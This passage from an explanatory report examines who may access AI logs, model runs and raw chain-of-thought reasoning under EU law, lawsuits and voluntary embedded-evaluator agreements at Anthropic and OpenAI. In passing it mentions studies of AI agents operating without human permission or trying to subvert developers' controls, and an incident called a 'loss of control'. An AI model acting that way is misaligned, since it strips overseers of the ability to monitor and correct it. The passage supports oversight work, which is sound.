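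The firm could then tell her that the gap probably determined the system's advice, which is far more useful than a list of everything in the prompt. The reruns don't show whether the gap also determined the recruiter's decision, since the recruiter may have had other reasons. To find out, the firm would have to ask the recruiter or rely on reasons written down at the time.

Article 86 doesn't expressly require an account of the model's internal process, so a log combined with reruns seems able to satisfy it in a case like this. A log alone usually wouldn't be enough, unless the pipeline applied a fixed, recorded rule. The deployer has to explain the decision, but a deployer that bought the software may not have the complete prompts or a way to rerun the pipeline. It would need to secure both in its contract with the provider.

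### When can authorities demand access to a model?

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind many pipelines, since August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a model's provider. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it request access to the model through the provider's programming interface or other suitable technical means, including source code, and it can fine a provider that refuses.

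This power clearly covers running the model. Article 92 doesn't mention raw reasoning, though "other suitable technical means" could arguably include it. The power is meant for assessing models, so it wouldn't help an employee who wanted to know why an assistant had written "12 weeks".

Lawsuits are another way to obtain records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Parties to a US civil case can usually demand relevant records from each other, although a judge may keep confidential ones from the public.

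### Access by agreement

The clearest precedent for sharing raw reasoning with outsiders is METR's pilot, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI.

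The companies could redact their own non-public information from the public report, but they had no right to approve the report itself. They could also leave the pilot without public notice at any time before they approved the use of that information. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

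After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for much broader access when serious incidents occur. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data and retrain to see whether the behaviour disappears.

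#### Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) noted that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access.

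*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, gives more of the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

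Most other evaluators will get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrowly defined investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, is in that tier.

#### OpenAI

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that evaluates how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings.

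Access agreements vary considerably. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They may read the raw chain of thought of a handful of models, as well as many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI must approve each staff member, decides whether to grant more access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

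Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). One of their questions is whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers' controls. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, an unusual condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

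Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) The criticism of the access is fair, since Transluce itself concedes the point. But an assessor is more independent if it can publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

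| Who gets access | Logs | Running the model | Raw reasoning | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public authorities, for high-risk systems | Yes, on a reasoned request | Not under the logging articles | Not required in the log | EU law |
| European Commission, for general-purpose models | Documents and information | Yes | Not mentioned | EU law |
| METR in its pilot | Information on use and monitoring | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
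| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, without customer data | Probably | Not among the reported exclusions | Voluntary |
| METR at OpenAI | Training and evaluation runs from one large training project | Yes, including versions saved during training | Not specified | Voluntary |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Evaluation results and flagged behaviour | Yes | Probably, given its questions | Voluntary |
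| Transluce at OpenAI | Transcripts of earlier runs | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |

None of the voluntary agreements is designed for auditing a customer's pipeline. Excluding customer data even rules out the logs that would contain a disputed answer from the benefits assistant.

### Reasons to restrict access to the reasoning

Companies object to sharing the chain of thought mainly because competitors could use it to train their own models, which is also their main objection to showing it to ordinary customers. Davies and Bearman add that a chain of thought sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Customer conversations may also contain personal data.

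Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the same information can be commercially valuable and relevant to a model's risks. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share details of a model's architecture if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of accidental leaks. Its statement doesn't cover reasoning. Google DeepMind may share raw chains of thought to help evaluators put an upper bound on a model's hidden abilities, if this is proportionate to a specific purpose.

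Davies and Bearman propose giving raw reasoning only to qualified outsiders, such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, under clear terms. The 2026 agreements add practical safeguards. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on devices supplied by OpenAI, which should make copying much harder. OpenAI can screen the staff for security risks and conflicts of interest. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the findings without OpenAI's redactions, so someone outside the company's management will see them in full.

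These safeguards also give the company more control over the audit. A company that approves individual evaluators could reject a critic on security grounds, and it could redact the evidence for an embarrassing finding as well as trade secrets. The right to challenge redactions in public helps, but readers still can't judge the redacted evidence.

The objections are weaker when an auditor needs the reasoning behind only one disputed answer. A single chain of thought would do little to help train a competing model, and the customer already has the rest of the conversation. If the customer's log holds an encrypted copy of the chain of thought, the model provider could decrypt it, check it for dangerous content and show it to an approved auditor, without letting the auditor into its offices or sharing anything about other customers.
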